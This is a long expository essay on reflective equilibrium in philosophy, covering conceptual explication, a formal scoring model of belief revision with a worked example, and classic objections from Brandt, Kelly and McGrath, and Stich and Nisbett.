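The condition of respect limits how far a concept may be revised, which addresses Strawson's objection that a new concept changes the subject. Suppose someone proposes that a society is democratic if and only if its government decides in the best interest of the people. Brun says that this may be a theory of beneficial government but is not a theory of democracy, because it would make us give up the firm commitment that people in a democracy take part in political decisions, directly or indirectly. Rawls argued in the same way that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a principle of justice. A logic with the invented connective "tonk" also fails, because it lets people infer anything from anything and so is not a theory of valid inference.

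Strawson was therefore right about some replacements. It is hard to say which ones, because the condition does not specify the commitments that make a subject what it is. Biologists went on studying fish after they excluded whales, which had been clear cases of fish, but a theorist who excluded participation would no longer be studying democracy. Baumberger and Brun maintain that only arguments about the subject and the purpose can settle such questions. The condition is therefore hard to apply in doubtful cases, but it does require a critic to identify the lost commitments and explain why losing them changes the subject.

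It also matters whose commitments count. A specialist's input commitments may already be far from other people's, so she could respect all of them and still produce a definition that doesn't help with the questions other people ask. Huang (2023) addresses this gap between philosophers' concepts and everyday ones in *Conceptual Engineering, Folk Commitments, and Reflective Equilibrium*. A biological definition of death, for example, may be of little use to someone who wonders whether death can affect us.

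Many philosophers reply to Strawson that a new concept does not change the subject if it preserves the function of the old one. Huang objects that philosophers cannot agree on what the functions are. Michael Hannon, following Edward Craig, thinks that the concept of knowledge serves mainly to identify reliable informants, while others think it signals when an inquiry may end. Philosophers also disagree about whether a concept has one function or several, and whether an old concept's functions may be divided among several new ones. The objection applies to Brun's reading of Carnap, on which similarity means preserving the explicandum's function, though Brun reduces the problem by considering only the contexts that matter for the task.

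Huang proposes instead that philosophers test a definition against folk commitments, which may be reactions to described cases, common-sense beliefs or ordinary ways of speaking. The philosopher proposes a definition, collects evidence of what people accept, and adjusts the definition. Neither the definition nor the folk commitments automatically take priority, so a single counterexample is not enough to reject a definition.

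Huang uses a survey by Brian Flanagan and Ivar Hannikainen on whether a law must be moral as one illustration. They asked participants about a statute, based on a belief in white supremacy, that allows people to marry only within their own race. Participants who condemned the statute more strongly were more inclined to deny that it was ultimately a true law, but no more inclined to deny that it was a law in some sense. Anyone who defines law without reference to morality would have to account for this reaction or explain why it is mistaken.

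The proposal gives philosophers somewhere to look for evidence, but it does not fully avoid the problem that Huang finds in appeals to function. Huang requires a definition to fit only one of the three types of folk commitment, but also shows that they can conflict, so a philosopher could choose whichever type favours her definition. For example, common sense holds that lying is wrong, yet people readily judge it permissible in particular cases. Akira Inoue and colleagues, whose paper Brun, Betz and Beisbart also summarise, make the weighting explicit. They presented thought experiments about distributive justice to members of the public and compared principles using a statistical criterion that rewards both fit and simplicity, so that some responses count as outliers, though someone still had to choose the criterion. Huang also accepts that the approach is for philosophers who want continuity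 with everyday thought, and that others see no need for it.

### Two definitions of democracy

People who define democracy differently may just be using one word for two things. Rawls suggested a now-popular way to understand such disputes. He thought rival theorists of justice share a concept of justice: just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. The theorists have different conceptions of justice because they disagree about what counts as arbitrary or proper.

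Brun accepts this analysis for simple cases, such as when people who dispute the voting age agree that to be enfranchised is to have the right to vote. But he doubts it works for many others. Some critics rejected Rawls's supposedly shared concept of justice, and theorists of freedom disagree even about the structure of "free", that is, whether a person is simply free, free from something, or free from something to do something. Theorists also often arrive at a concept only by developing a theory, so their rivals are unlikely to share it.

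Brun proposes that theorists need a shared starting point, and that commitments can provide it without a common definition. He borrows Carnap's test for clarifying an explicandum. Two theorists are not talking past each other if it is "practically clear" to them that they use the word in the same way in the relevant contexts, meaning that each can correctly predict how the other will use it in most simple, ordinary cases. They might agree, for example, that Sweden is a democracy, that North Korea is not, and that democracy requires voting. They can still disagree about difficult cases, and one may be more willing than the other to give up the view that ancient Athens was a democracy.

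Agreement about examples depends on the meaning of other words. Two people who both say "Macedonia is democratic" have not agreed if one means the country and the other means the Greek region. Brun concedes that the theorists must also share commitments about neighbouring topics. He does not think this is a special weakness of his account, since a shared definition would also depend on shared meanings.

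From such a starting point, the theorists may reach different definitions because they have different purposes. If one wants to compare 150 countries statistically, she may define democracy by regular competitive elections, which are easy to record. If the other wants to judge whether constitutions treat citizens as equals, he may require an equal opportunity to influence decisions. Once they notice that their purposes differ, they have little left to argue about. The same is true if they rely on different background theories.

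Two theorists may reach different definitions even when they share the same initial commitments, purposes and background theories. For example, both might initially accept that Athens was a democracy and that everyone subject to a democracy's laws must have a say in them. These commitments conflict, because women and slaves in Athens had no say in its laws. A theorist who starts with the example of Athens might define democracy as rule by the citizens and leave open who the citizens are. One who starts with the general claim might define it as rule by everyone subject to the laws, and conclude that Athens was not a democracy. The result can thus depend on the order in which theorists deal with conflicts. It can also depend on how they weigh simplicity against scope, and sometimes two adjustments are equally good and a theorist just has to choose one.

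If both definitions meet the conditions, each theorist has to admit that the other's is as well justified as her own. They also now use one word for two concepts, so they can easily talk past each other if they forget how the two concepts arose. Brun leaves open whether they should stand by their definitions, modify them or suspend judgment. For moral views, Folke Tersman argues that people should not use a judgment as input if equally competent people reject it. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart report, this makes radically different outcomes less likely. But Tersman admits that with fewer judgments to satisfy, people will more often find that the evidence does not single out one position.

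### Is the standard too vague?

If the weights are open and several definitions can pass, every sensible inquiry might pass. Critics such as Richard Foley and Timothy Williamson have complained that reflective equilibrium tells people to consider their reasons and resolve conflicts as they think best, which they would do anyway. Some of Rawls's later descriptions are open to this complaint. In 1975, for example, he described the goal as whatever view a person would still hold after weighing every workable alternative and the good arguments for each.

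Beisbart and Brun reply that a more specific version rules out a good deal. Under that version, no starting point is beyond revision, no commitment is justified in isolation, and mutual support alone is not enough. The standard gives no guidance on when to trust intuition or memory, but they argue that a general theory of justification shouldn't. They compare it to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists leave it to other inquiries to find out which processes are reliable. The comparison reasonably defends leaving out the sources of evidence, but it doesn't help with the weights, and Beisbart and Brun concede that no further specification of the conditions would prevent ties between positions.

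D. W. Haslett concluded that a method that can justify incompatible positions can justify everything and therefore nothing. Beisbart and Brun answer that justification does not guarantee truth, so incompatible positions can both be justified. Their example is two rival explanations of what happens when someone measures a quantum system. Bohmian mechanics and the GRW theory each do better by some standards and worse by others, and it would be strange to respond by inventing a new theory of justification. Haslett's conclusion also does not follow, since a standard can admit two definitions of democracy and still exclude a third that describes only beneficial government.

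Defenders of reflective equilibrium could cheat by answering each objection with a different version of the view. Beisbart and Brun therefore look for a single version that can meet eight common objections. Their version applies to any field and gives intuitions no special role. It is wide and requires independent credibility. Its aim is to understand a subject through a theory, so virtues such as simplicity can matter even if they don't make a theory more likely to be true. It is an ideal that people approximate, although logicians and mathematicians may have reached it for the elementary parts of their subjects.

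Beisbart and Brun note that a defence of reflective equilibrium becomes less interesting if it rejects too many of the critics' expectations. Their own defence rejects several, including the expectation that the method will lead to the truth or to a single answer. This probably matters less for definitions than for other claims, since an explicatum is stipulated and several may be adequate. But it matters more for the commitments that support the definition, because those can be false. If the standard is an ideal, "passing" must also be partly comparative. Elgin requires only that a position be at least as good as any available alternative, so a definition may pass today and fail when someone thinks of a better one.

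Brun, Betz and Beisbart think many debates about reflective equilibrium have been inconclusive because earlier descriptions of it were vague. The papers they introduce do not yet agree on a list of conditions. In the minimal definition Michael W. Schmidt proposes, people start from their current beliefs and the theories they consider relevant, are prepared to revise any belief, consider as wide a system of beliefs as possible, and choose the most plausible system that their time and resources allow. Further requirements, such as starting only from considered judgments, would need separate justification.

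Ben Martin rejects even the requirement of agreement, at least for logic. He prefers to compare logical theories by how well they explain and predict judgments about inferences. He holds that some judgments, such as those about certain steps in mathematical proofs, are not open to revision, and that it can be rational to accept a theory and keep a judgment that conflicts with it. If he is right, a definition of validity could deserve acceptance even though it fails the first condition on the list.

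Beisbart and Brun consider the most pressing open problem to be how the process of adjustment relates to the state it is meant to reach. A definition might pass whenever it meets the conditions for that state, regardless of how its author arrived at it. Alternatively, it might pass because permissible steps led to it, in which case someone first has to say which steps are permissible.

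## Can the process be written as an algorithm?

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) present a formal model that specifies the target state and the permissible steps precisely enough for a computer to carry out the steps. They were answering critics who suspected that reflective equilibrium is a set of metaphors with no consistent content. A simple model can answer these critics, because one working version proves that a consistent version exists. Showing that the model describes explication is harder, because explication replaces concepts, while the sentences in the model never change their meaning.

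### The pool of sentences

The model starts with a pool of sentences relevant to a topic, along with the negation of each sentence. A pool about fish might include "trout are fish", "whales are fish", and the definition of a fish as a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate.

The modeller also supplies a list of valid arguments whose premises and conclusions all come from the pool. For example, "whales are not fish" could follow from the definition and the fact that whales are warm-blooded, which the modeller can add to the pool or take for granted as background. The model therefore represents a narrow reflective equilibrium, and background theories enter it only through the arguments they make valid. The pool and the list stay fixed during the process.

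A person's commitments are the sentences in the pool that she accepts. She need not have a view on every sentence. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but she can accept sentences that conflict less directly, such as the definition and "whales are fish". A theory is also a set of sentences from the pool, called principles. Any sentence in the pool can be a principle, even one about a single case. Unlike the commitments, the theory must be fully consistent, given the arguments. Its content is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves.

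### Three measures and a score

The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures, each with a maximum of 1. In the formulas below, C stands for the current commitments, C₀ for the initial ones and T for the theory. N is the number of pairs in the pool, each consisting of a sentence and its negation.

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. For each pair, the model assigns a penalty:

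- 1 if the person accepts a sentence that the theory contradicts or does not imply;
- 0.3 if the theory implies a sentence on which she has no view;
- 0 in all other cases.

If these penalties add up to D, then account(C, T) = 1 − (D/N)².

Faithfulness measures how close the current commitments, C, are to the initial ones, C₀. The penalty is 1 for each initial commitment the person has dropped or reversed, and there is no penalty for new commitments. If the penalties total E, then faithfulness(C | C₀) = 1 − (E/N)².

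Systematicity measures how few principles the theory needs relative to its content:

systematicity(T) = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the content))²

A theory with no principles gets 0.

The formulas square the total penalty, so each further departure lowers the score by more than the one before. In a pool of seven pairs, the first full penalty lowers account by 1/49, the second by 3/49 and the third by 5/49. Beisbart and colleagues intend small failures of fit to matter little and large ones to matter a lot.

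A drawback of the formula for systematicity is that a theory with a single principle always scores 1, however little it implies. Someone whose only initial commitment is "trout are fish" can therefore adopt that sentence as her whole theory and get the highest score on all three measures, even though the theory explains nothing.

The overall score, which Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function, is a weighted sum:

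Z(C, T | C₀) = αA · account(C, T) + αS · systematicity(T) + αF · faithfulness(C | C₀)

The weights αA, αS and αF are non-negative and add up to 1. In the published examples they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10.

A state is a global optimum if no other state has a higher Z for the same initial commitments. Because a state can score high even when its commitments contradict its theory, a global optimum is an equilibrium state only if the two are consistent. It is a full equilibrium state if the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

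### Alternating revisions

The process starts from the initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. The person first keeps her commitments fixed, compares all consistent theories in the pool and adopts the one that gives the highest Z. She then keeps this theory fixed, compares all permissible sets of commitments and adopts the set with the highest Z. If several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one of them at random. She alternates between the two revisions until neither changes anything.

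Someone revising the theory only has to balance account against systematicity, because faithfulness does not depend on the theory. Systematicity does not depend on the commitments, so revising those means balancing account against faithfulness.

This requires a lot of searching. A person can accept a sentence, accept its negation or have no view, so seven pairs allow 3⁷ = 2,187 sets of commitments, and twenty pairs allow about 3.5 billion. Goodman imagined people amending one rule or one inference at a time. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that their steps are unrealistic in this respect, and suggest a variant in which a person changes at most one commitment per revision. This variant would not change the definition of the target state.

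### A worked example

The published examples all use seven sentences, s1 to s7, and their negations. The sentences have no particular content, but one can think of s1 and s2 as rival definitions and of the other five as claims about cases. The arguments are as follows:

- s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and ¬s6.
- s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and ¬s4.

The two definitions agree about s5 but disagree about s4 and s6, so they cannot both be true. A theory with s1 as its only principle therefore implies ¬s2, and its full content is the six sentences s1, ¬s2, s3, s4, s5 and ¬s6. If s2 is the only principle instead, the content is ¬s1, s2, ¬s4, s5, s6 and s7.

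Suppose a person initially accepts s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7. These commitments are consistent, but no single principle implies all of them. Her revisions can go as follows, with the scores rounded to four places:

| Revision | Principles | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Theory | s2, s3 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9478 | 0.9796 | 1 | 0.9705 |
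| 2. Commitments | s2, s3 | ¬s1, s2, s3, ¬s4, s5, s6, s7 | 1 | 0.9796 | 0.9796 | 0.9867 |
| 3. Theory | s2 | ¬s1, s2, s3, ¬s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9796 | 1 | 0.9796 | 0.9908 |
| 4. Commitments | s2 | ¬s1, s2, ¬s4, s5, s6, s7 | 1 | 1 | 0.9184 | 0.9918 |

In revision 1, the theory with principles s2 and s3 agrees with her about s3, s5, s6 and s7. It contradicts s4, for a penalty of 1, and implies ¬s1 and s2, on which she has no view, for a penalty of 0.3 each. The total is 1.6, so account is 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.9478. With s2 as the only principle, the theory would also fail to account for s3, so the total penalty would rise to 2.6 and Z would be only 0.9517.

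In revision 2, she accepts everything the theory implies, which means reversing her view of s4. Theory and commitments now agree completely, but the process continues. In revision 3, she removes s3 from the principles. This would have been a bad idea at the start, because the fit was already poor and the change would have lowered weighted account by 0.0300 while raising weighted systematicity by 0.0112. Now that the fit is perfect, the same change lowers weighted account by only 0.0071. She takes this indirect route because the penalties are squared. If account, systematicity and faithfulness fell in a straight line, she would choose a single principle at once.

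In revision 4, she also gives up s3 as a commitment. She gains 0.0071 in account and loses 0.0061 in faithfulness. Another round changes nothing, so the process stops at a full equilibrium state.

The same person could have ended up with the rival definition. In revision 1, the principles s1 and s7 score exactly as well as s2 and s3, so the model chooses between them at random. If it picks s1 and s7, she ends with s1 as her only principle and the commitments s1, ¬s2, s3, s4, s5 and ¬s6. This state is also a full equilibrium, with the same score of 0.9918. She starts with the same commitments and weights in both runs and follows the rules in both, so which of the two incompatible definitions she adopts depends on a random choice.

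Another published starting point differs only in that the person initially accepts ¬s6 instead of s6, so she begins with s3, s4, s5, ¬s6 and s7. Now s1 implies four of her five commitments and s2 implies only two, so the choice between the two definitions is no longer random, and every run ends with s1 as the only principle. She gives up s7, which s1 does not imply, and keeps the rest, for a score of 0.9980. The best she could do with s2 as her only principle is 0.9847.

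### Why commitments do not drift away one by one

The model always measures faithfulness against the initial commitments, not the latest ones, so later losses lower it by more. When the person in the first run gives up s3, she has already reversed s4, so losing s3 lowers faithfulness by 3/49 instead of 1/49. After weighting, the reduction is 0.0061 instead of 0.0020. Both figures are below the 0.0071 she gains in account, so she gives up s3 either way. But losing one more initial commitment would lower weighted faithfulness by 0.0102, so she would keep it even if her theory did not imply it.

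If the model compared each set of commitments only with the previous set, she could give up her initial commitments one at a time, with a penalty of just 0.0020 for each, and end up with a theory of a different subject. Comparing every set with the initial commitments prevents this, which fits the idea that those commitments determine the subject of the inquiry.

However, it prevents only losses. A person can acquire any number of new opinions without penalty, as long as her theory implies them. In the first run, she ends up accepting s2 and rejecting s1, although she began with no view on either.

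The fixed reference point also makes the model less flexible than the informal account, in which a person has to respect later evidence too. In the model, a naturalist who dissects a whale halfway through cannot add the result to C₀. An initial commitment also keeps its full influence even if its source turns out to be unreliable. All commitments count equally, so a firm conviction is as easy to give up as a hunch. Beisbart and colleagues say that different weights would be easy to add, and that they left them out to limit the number of adjustable quantities.

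### What one can prove about the process

Because the rules are exact, we can prove some general claims about them. The simplest is that Z never falls. Whenever a person revises her theory or her commitments, her current theory or set of commitments is among the options, so the best option cannot score lower than the current one.

The process therefore always ends. A person makes a change only if it raises Z, since in a tie she keeps what she has, so she can never return to an earlier state. A finite pool allows only finitely many states, so she eventually runs out of improvements.

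The process can end in a state that is not a global optimum, because each revision changes either the theory or the commitments, and sometimes a better state can be reached only by changing both at once. Such endings seem to be uncommon in small cases. In a sample of 500 random sets of initial commitments for the seven-sentence example, 95% of the processes ended at a global optimum.

Beisbart and colleagues also claim that every global optimum can be reached by a process from some set of initial commitments. Their proof starts from the optimum's own commitments. The optimum's theory is already the best one for those commitments, so the first revision selects it, or may select it if there is a tie. If the optimum is a full equilibrium state, account and faithfulness are then both at their maximum and nothing changes further.

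The proof covers full equilibrium states, but it appears to have a gap for other optima, because a new starting point changes what faithfulness measures. Someone might start with s1, ¬s3, ¬s4, s5, ¬s6 and s7. One global optimum for her has s1 as its only principle and reverses ¬s3 and ¬s4, but keeps s7, because losing a third commitment would reduce faithfulness too much. For someone else who starts with exactly the commitments of that optimum, s7 would be the first loss and would reduce faithfulness only a little, so he drops it and leaves the optimum. This does not refute the claim, because the optimum can result from the first person's starting point.

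The claim guarantees only that every optimum can be reached from some starting point, not that a particular person can reach the best state from where she starts.

### The choice of weights

The outcome can change with the weights. In another published example, the person begins with s2, s3, s4 and s5, which are inconsistent because s2 implies ¬s4. With the published weights, she adopts s1 as her only principle, reverses s2 and reaches a full equilibrium state.

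Suppose the weights of account and faithfulness are swapped, so that account is 0.10 and faithfulness is 0.35. She now does better to keep s2 than to give it up, even though s2 contradicts her theory. The global optimum scores 0.9980 and is not an equilibrium state. With the same weights, someone who begins with s3, s4, s5, ¬s6 and s7 does best to keep s7 alongside the principle s1. These are consistent, but s1 does not imply s7, so this optimum is an equilibrium state but not a full one.

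Small changes to the weights make no difference to most of the published results. Beisbart and colleagues also prove that if several sets of weights produce the same global optima, any average of those sets does too. This makes it easier to check how much a result depends on the exact weights, but it does not determine which weights are right.

They mention several ways to set the weights: particular weights might be part of what reflective equilibrium is, the weights might vary with the topic, or each person might be free to choose her own. The drawback of the last option is that one could explain almost any change of mind afterwards by finding weights to fit it. The informal account is of little help because it leaves the weights open until particular choices arise, whereas the model needs three numbers before the first step.

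Still, the model makes some old disputes easier to study. Critics such as Brandt have complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In the model, this is a question about how much weight to give faithfulness, and one can vary the weight and compare the results.

The model also bears on whether justification comes from the state or the process. Beisbart and colleagues mostly treat the process as a means to the state, and judge its rules by whether they tend to produce high scores. A summary on the project's website, DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, goes a little further and claims that the simulations justify the method instrumentally. That holds only if Z measures something worth having. The rules select whatever raises Z, so often reaching a high Z is evidence that they search well, but not that a high-scoring definition is a good one.

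### Is it a model of explication?

The modeller has to put everything that could matter into the pool before the process begins. The model can select a definition of *piscis* only if the modeller has already written it down and worked out what it implies. It cannot generate new definitions, although thinking of a good definition is a large part of explication.

The fixed list of arguments also rules out changes of meaning, because what follows from a sentence depends partly on what its words mean. Once biologists use "fish" for *piscis*, "this animal is a fish" implies "this animal is cold-blooded", which it did not imply before. To represent the change, the modeller would have to add an argument halfway through, and the rules do not allow this.

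Putting both "fish" and "piscis" into the pool would not by itself avoid the problem. "Whales are fish" and "whales are not pisces" are consistent, so the new definition would give no reason to reconsider whether whales are fish. It would not even imply "trout are fish", and the model would penalise it for every commitment about fish that the person holds. The modeller could add sentences that connect the two words, such as "anything that is a fish and cold-blooded is a piscis". But deciding which connections to add means deciding how the new concept should resemble the old one, which is the judgment that the explication was supposed to involve.

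If the pool contains only one word, revising "whales are fish" counts in the model as a change of opinion about whales. This corresponds fairly well to adjusting the explicandum in Brun's account, but it leaves out the step in which an explicatum replaces the adjusted explicandum.

The model also captures only some of what makes an explicatum good. Faithfulness measures how many initial commitments survive, but not whether anyone can explain the loss of the others. The model has no measure of exactness. Systematicity depends on the number of principles, however complicated each one is, so a single sentence listing every fish would count as simple as a definition. Beisbart and colleagues reply that the modeller can keep such sentences out of the pool. That would work, but the result would then depend on another judgment made beforehand.

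When a definition ranks first, one may conclude only that it beat the rivals in the pool, given the listed arguments and the chosen weights. Someone who doubts the result should probably examine those choices first, since the calculation is easy to check. These limits don't affect the original aim of showing that reflective equilibrium can be stated consistently.

There is a more general reason to doubt that such an algorithm is enough. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) contrasts mathematical optimisation, which seeks a solution to a formally specified objective, with the substantive revision of principles and judgments in reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues' model revises both principles and judgments, so the contrast does not apply to it straightforwardly, but the model does keep its objective fixed. If a person discovers during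 the process that she cares more about precision than about simplicity, the model has no step that lets her change the objective accordingly.

*A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes a different kind of formal method, one that lets meanings change. To interpret an argument, the interpreter keeps a set of meaning postulates, which are statements that fix how the argument's terms are related. In each round, she adds a candidate formalisation of the argument to this working theory and tests whether the result is valid, consistent and free of circularity. The first attempts usually fail, so she changes the formalisation or the postulates and tries again. The developers were still working on how to state this search as an optimisation problem. Their procedure is closer to explication in that it can revise meanings, but Beisbart and colleagues offer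 a complete scoring rule and a proof that their process ends.

### Two other formal approaches

Freivogel (2021), in *Modelling Reflective Equilibrium with Belief Revision Theory*, starts from belief revision theory, a branch of logic that studies how a set of beliefs should change in response to new information. The theory sets general conditions that every rational change should meet. Freivogel builds on an operation called semi-revision, in which a person considers a new claim together with her old beliefs and may reject the claim if it fits badly. This resembles mutual adjustment, since neither the new claim nor the old beliefs automatically take priority. Semi-revision has no way to tell whether one state is more stable than another, so Freivogel adds one.

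This approach is attractive because the conditions on each change are justified independently of any score. But belief revision normally works within a fixed formal language, so it does not by itself explain how a new concept enters that language.

Dellsén's *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* describes the target state but gives no rules for reaching it. Dellsén identifies a person's judgments with her credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Credences can reflect that people are more certain of some judgments than of others, which Beisbart and colleagues leave out. In his account, a person either accepts a theory or does not. Accepting a claim means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, which a person can do without thinking the claim likely to be true.

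Dellsén shows that we cannot connect the two by accepting every claim whose probability exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and two independent claims each have a probability of 0.8. A person would accept each claim but not their conjunction, which has a probability of only 0.64.

His Optimality Model therefore compares comprehensive theories, each of which answers every question a person has about the topic. She is in reflective equilibrium if her credences obey the laws of probability and every claim she accepts follows from the comprehensive theory she considers more probable than any other. Since the accepted claims all follow from one theory, they and everything they imply are consistent.

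Suppose someone gives three comprehensive theories of ethics probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. She accepts the first, and with it a claim that the other two deny, although she thinks this claim is more likely false than true. Dellsén regards this as an advantage, because philosophers often accept an implausible consequence for the sake of a theory that does well as a whole. He also does not require her to raise her credence in what she accepts. In his equilibrium, a person can accept a theory and still doubt many of its implications, whereas a full equilibrium state in Beisbart and colleagues' model requires her commitments to match the theory exactly.

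Dellsén needs no weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness, but he relies on the person's credences to compare theories. This suits theories that can be true or false, such as a theory of which actions are right, better than it suits explication. The definition of *piscis* is a stipulation, and it is hard to see what it would mean for a stipulation to have a probability of 0.4. The person could give a probability to the claim that *piscis* will prove more useful in biology than its rivals, but would then need some other way to judge what makes a concept useful.

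## Does agreement justify anything if the starting point was bad?

The formal models take a person's opinions largely as given and include no penalty for foolish ones. Critics have raised this problem since the early 1970s. One objection concerns starting-point dependence, the degree to which the initial commitments determine the final definition. People who start with different commitments may end with different definitions. The more serious objection is that bad commitments lead to a bad result, even if everyone starts with the same ones.

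### Confidence and credibility

Brandt's objection of 1979 amounts to this argument:

1. A person enters the process with moral beliefs that she holds with some confidence.
2. Her confidence in a moral belief is no evidence that the belief deserves it.
3. Agreement cannot give beliefs support if none of them had any before.
4. Therefore, agreement among her moral beliefs gives her no reason to accept them.

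The finished set might be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "coherent fiction".

Singer adds a reason to think that confidence is sometimes misplaced. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a large person off a footbridge to stop it. Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer explains this by arguing that humans evolved strong reactions to killing at close quarters, which has always been possible, while runaway trolleys have existed for only a century or two. He thinks it makes no moral difference how long a way of killing has been available, so he concludes that reflective equilibrium gives such judgments too much weight.

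Defenders of reflective equilibrium can accept premise 3. Goodman and Elgin do, which is why independent credibility is a condition on the finished position. The dispute is therefore about premise 2. Beisbart and Brun agree that confidence and credibility differ, but they think the two are correlated, because a normal person's sense of what deserves belief is reasonably accurate. They add that many initial commitments may have no independent credibility, provided the process removes them.

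Whether the correlation holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between subjects. If Singer is right about the footbridge, it fails there. A person who accepts his explanation can treat it as a background theory and drop the reactions it discredits. Other evidence of distortion is harder to use. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A philosopher who reads their study learns that she is probably susceptible, but not which of her judgments to distrust.

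Appealing to independent credibility therefore gives only a conditional answer to Brandt. If none of a person's beliefs have it, she is not in reflective equilibrium, however well they fit together, so her case does not refute the standard. But she may be unable to tell that she doesn't meet the standard.

### A faultless process from an absurd start

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) ask what happens to a person who makes no mistakes after a terrible beginning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

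1. A person could judge, while calm, well informed and without a stake in the matter, that killing at random is morally required.
2. She could adjust her commitments and principles faultlessly and still hold this judgment at the end.
3. She would not be justified in holding it.
4. Therefore, carrying out the process faultlessly is not enough for justification.

Premise 1 can be true because Rawls's requirements for considered judgments concern the circumstances in which a person judges, not the content of her judgments. Carl Knight, who has defended reflective equilibrium in political philosophy, doubts that the obvious remedy, admitting only judgments that are already justified, is a good idea. Anyone applying this remedy must know in advance which judgments are justified, and defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly think that people should settle this during the process, when they can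 consult all the relevant theories. Adopting it would also concede much of the objection, since some of the justification would have to come from outside the process.

Rawls's filter, which removes judgments a person holds without confidence, can make a bad starting point worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who is also somewhat drawn to equality and liberty, though he has little confidence in either. The filter would remove his views about equality and liberty, which are the ones most likely to make him reconsider his far-right commitments.

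Some defenders reject premise 3. Yuri Cath suggests that it may not be unreasonable for people with radically different beliefs to reach conclusions that look perverse to everyone else. Others accept the conclusion. Scanlon holds that someone can be well informed and search conscientiously without being justified, because justification also depends on which judgments she started with and whether each adjustment was a good one. Knight compares such a person to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, whose findings are unreasonable even though he seems to follow scientific procedure.

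Scanlon's answer is better because it does not require anyone to call the belief in random killing justified. But a defender of reflective equilibrium who gives this answer can no longer cite agreement, or even a careful process, as sufficient support for a definition.

Premise 2 is less realistic than it looks. A person who thinks random killing is required probably also thinks that she should keep her promises and that nobody should kill her children, and these commitments would conflict with that belief as soon as she looked for principles to fit all her judgments. She could keep her judgment about killing only if she lacked nearly all the moral commitments that other people have. An imaginary case is enough to show that the process does not guarantee justification, but it gives little evidence of how often the process fails.

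### Gamblers in equilibrium

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, used real people instead. Their target was Goodman's account of valid inference.

Their best-known case is the gambler's fallacy. Many people think that in a fair game, a number becomes more likely to come up the longer it has failed to appear. Some have defended this rule in print. An 1874 edition of Henry Coppée's *Elements of Logic* claims that if one face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, its chances improve "until they approach very near to certainty". Coppée was a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania.

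In another case, experimenters gave people figures like these: of 664 patients who had a treatment, 581 recovered, and of 328 who did not, 287 recovered. The recovery rate is 87.5% in both groups, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment works. Many people still concluded that it did because most of the treated patients had recovered, and they were willing to endorse the general rule behind this inference. People also make mistakes about height. If both parents are taller than about 95% of adults of their sex, their children will on average be closer to normal height, because the correlation between parents' and children's heights is imperfect, but people tend to expect the children to be equally exceptional on average.

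Applied to the gambler's rule, the argument is:

1. On Goodman's account, a rule of inference is justified if it agrees with the inferences people make and accept.
2. The gambler's rule agrees with the inferences that many people make and accept.
3. The gambler's rule is not justified.
4. Therefore, Goodman's account is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to Goodman's theory of definition. If a group of gamblers defined "valid prediction" by adjusting their rules and the inferences they accept until the two agreed, their definition could count the gambler's fallacy as valid.

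The evidence for premise 2 is uneven. The experiments on treatment and height show that people make these inferences and state matching rules when asked. For the gambler's fallacy, Stich and Nisbett rely mainly on anecdote and Coppée. They admit there is less evidence that people's faulty rules are in equilibrium than that people use them.

A defender of Goodman could therefore say that a rule is in stable equilibrium only if it survives comparison with a person's other beliefs. Stich and Nisbett themselves talked people out of the gambler's fallacy by asking how past throws could affect later ones. But they also led a few people who rejected the fallacy to doubt themselves, by arguing that a fair coin produces about as many tails as heads in the long run, so extra tails must follow a run of heads. For moral reasons, they stopped before converting anyone, so their claim that suitable guidance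 could lead people to accept many invalid rules is partly conjecture.

The argument that tails are due after a run of heads contains a mistake that a person can learn to see. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times and then splits the next 1,000 tosses evenly. Heads now account for 510 of 1,010 tosses, or 50.5%. The proportion has moved close to half without any extra tails, because the later tosses greatly outnumber the early ones. Someone who understands this has a reason to reject the fallacy that does not depend on which professor she heard from most recently.

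This is a good case for wide reflective equilibrium. Elgin argues that probability theory is a relevant background theory here, and that people justified in accepting it can reject the fallacy. But background theories help only if they have support of their own. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version after Rawls, requires them to rest partly on judgments other than those the principles are meant to account for. If a gambler believes in a theory of luck only because he feels that certain numbers must come up soon, the theory adds no support to his rule.

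Bringing in background theories, as wide reflective equilibrium does, also cannot help a person whose background theories are all bad. Stich later complained that even in wide reflective equilibrium, a person could still end up with "some quite daffy inferential rule". Beisbart and Brun reply that Stich asks too much, since a person can be justified in believing something false, given what she has to go on. They do expect an account of justification to help people find and correct commitments that are unjustified given their situation, and they think background theories and the demand for mutual support make this possible. They add that some starting points may be so bad that the person never reaches equilibrium, in which case she has no strong justification.

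### Whose equilibrium?

A bolder defender of Goodman could say that the gambler's rule is justified for gamblers, though not for anyone else. Stich and Nisbett find this bizarre. They reply that Goodman was analysing what people mean by "justified", and that nearly everyone who considers the case would say the gambler's inference isn't justified.

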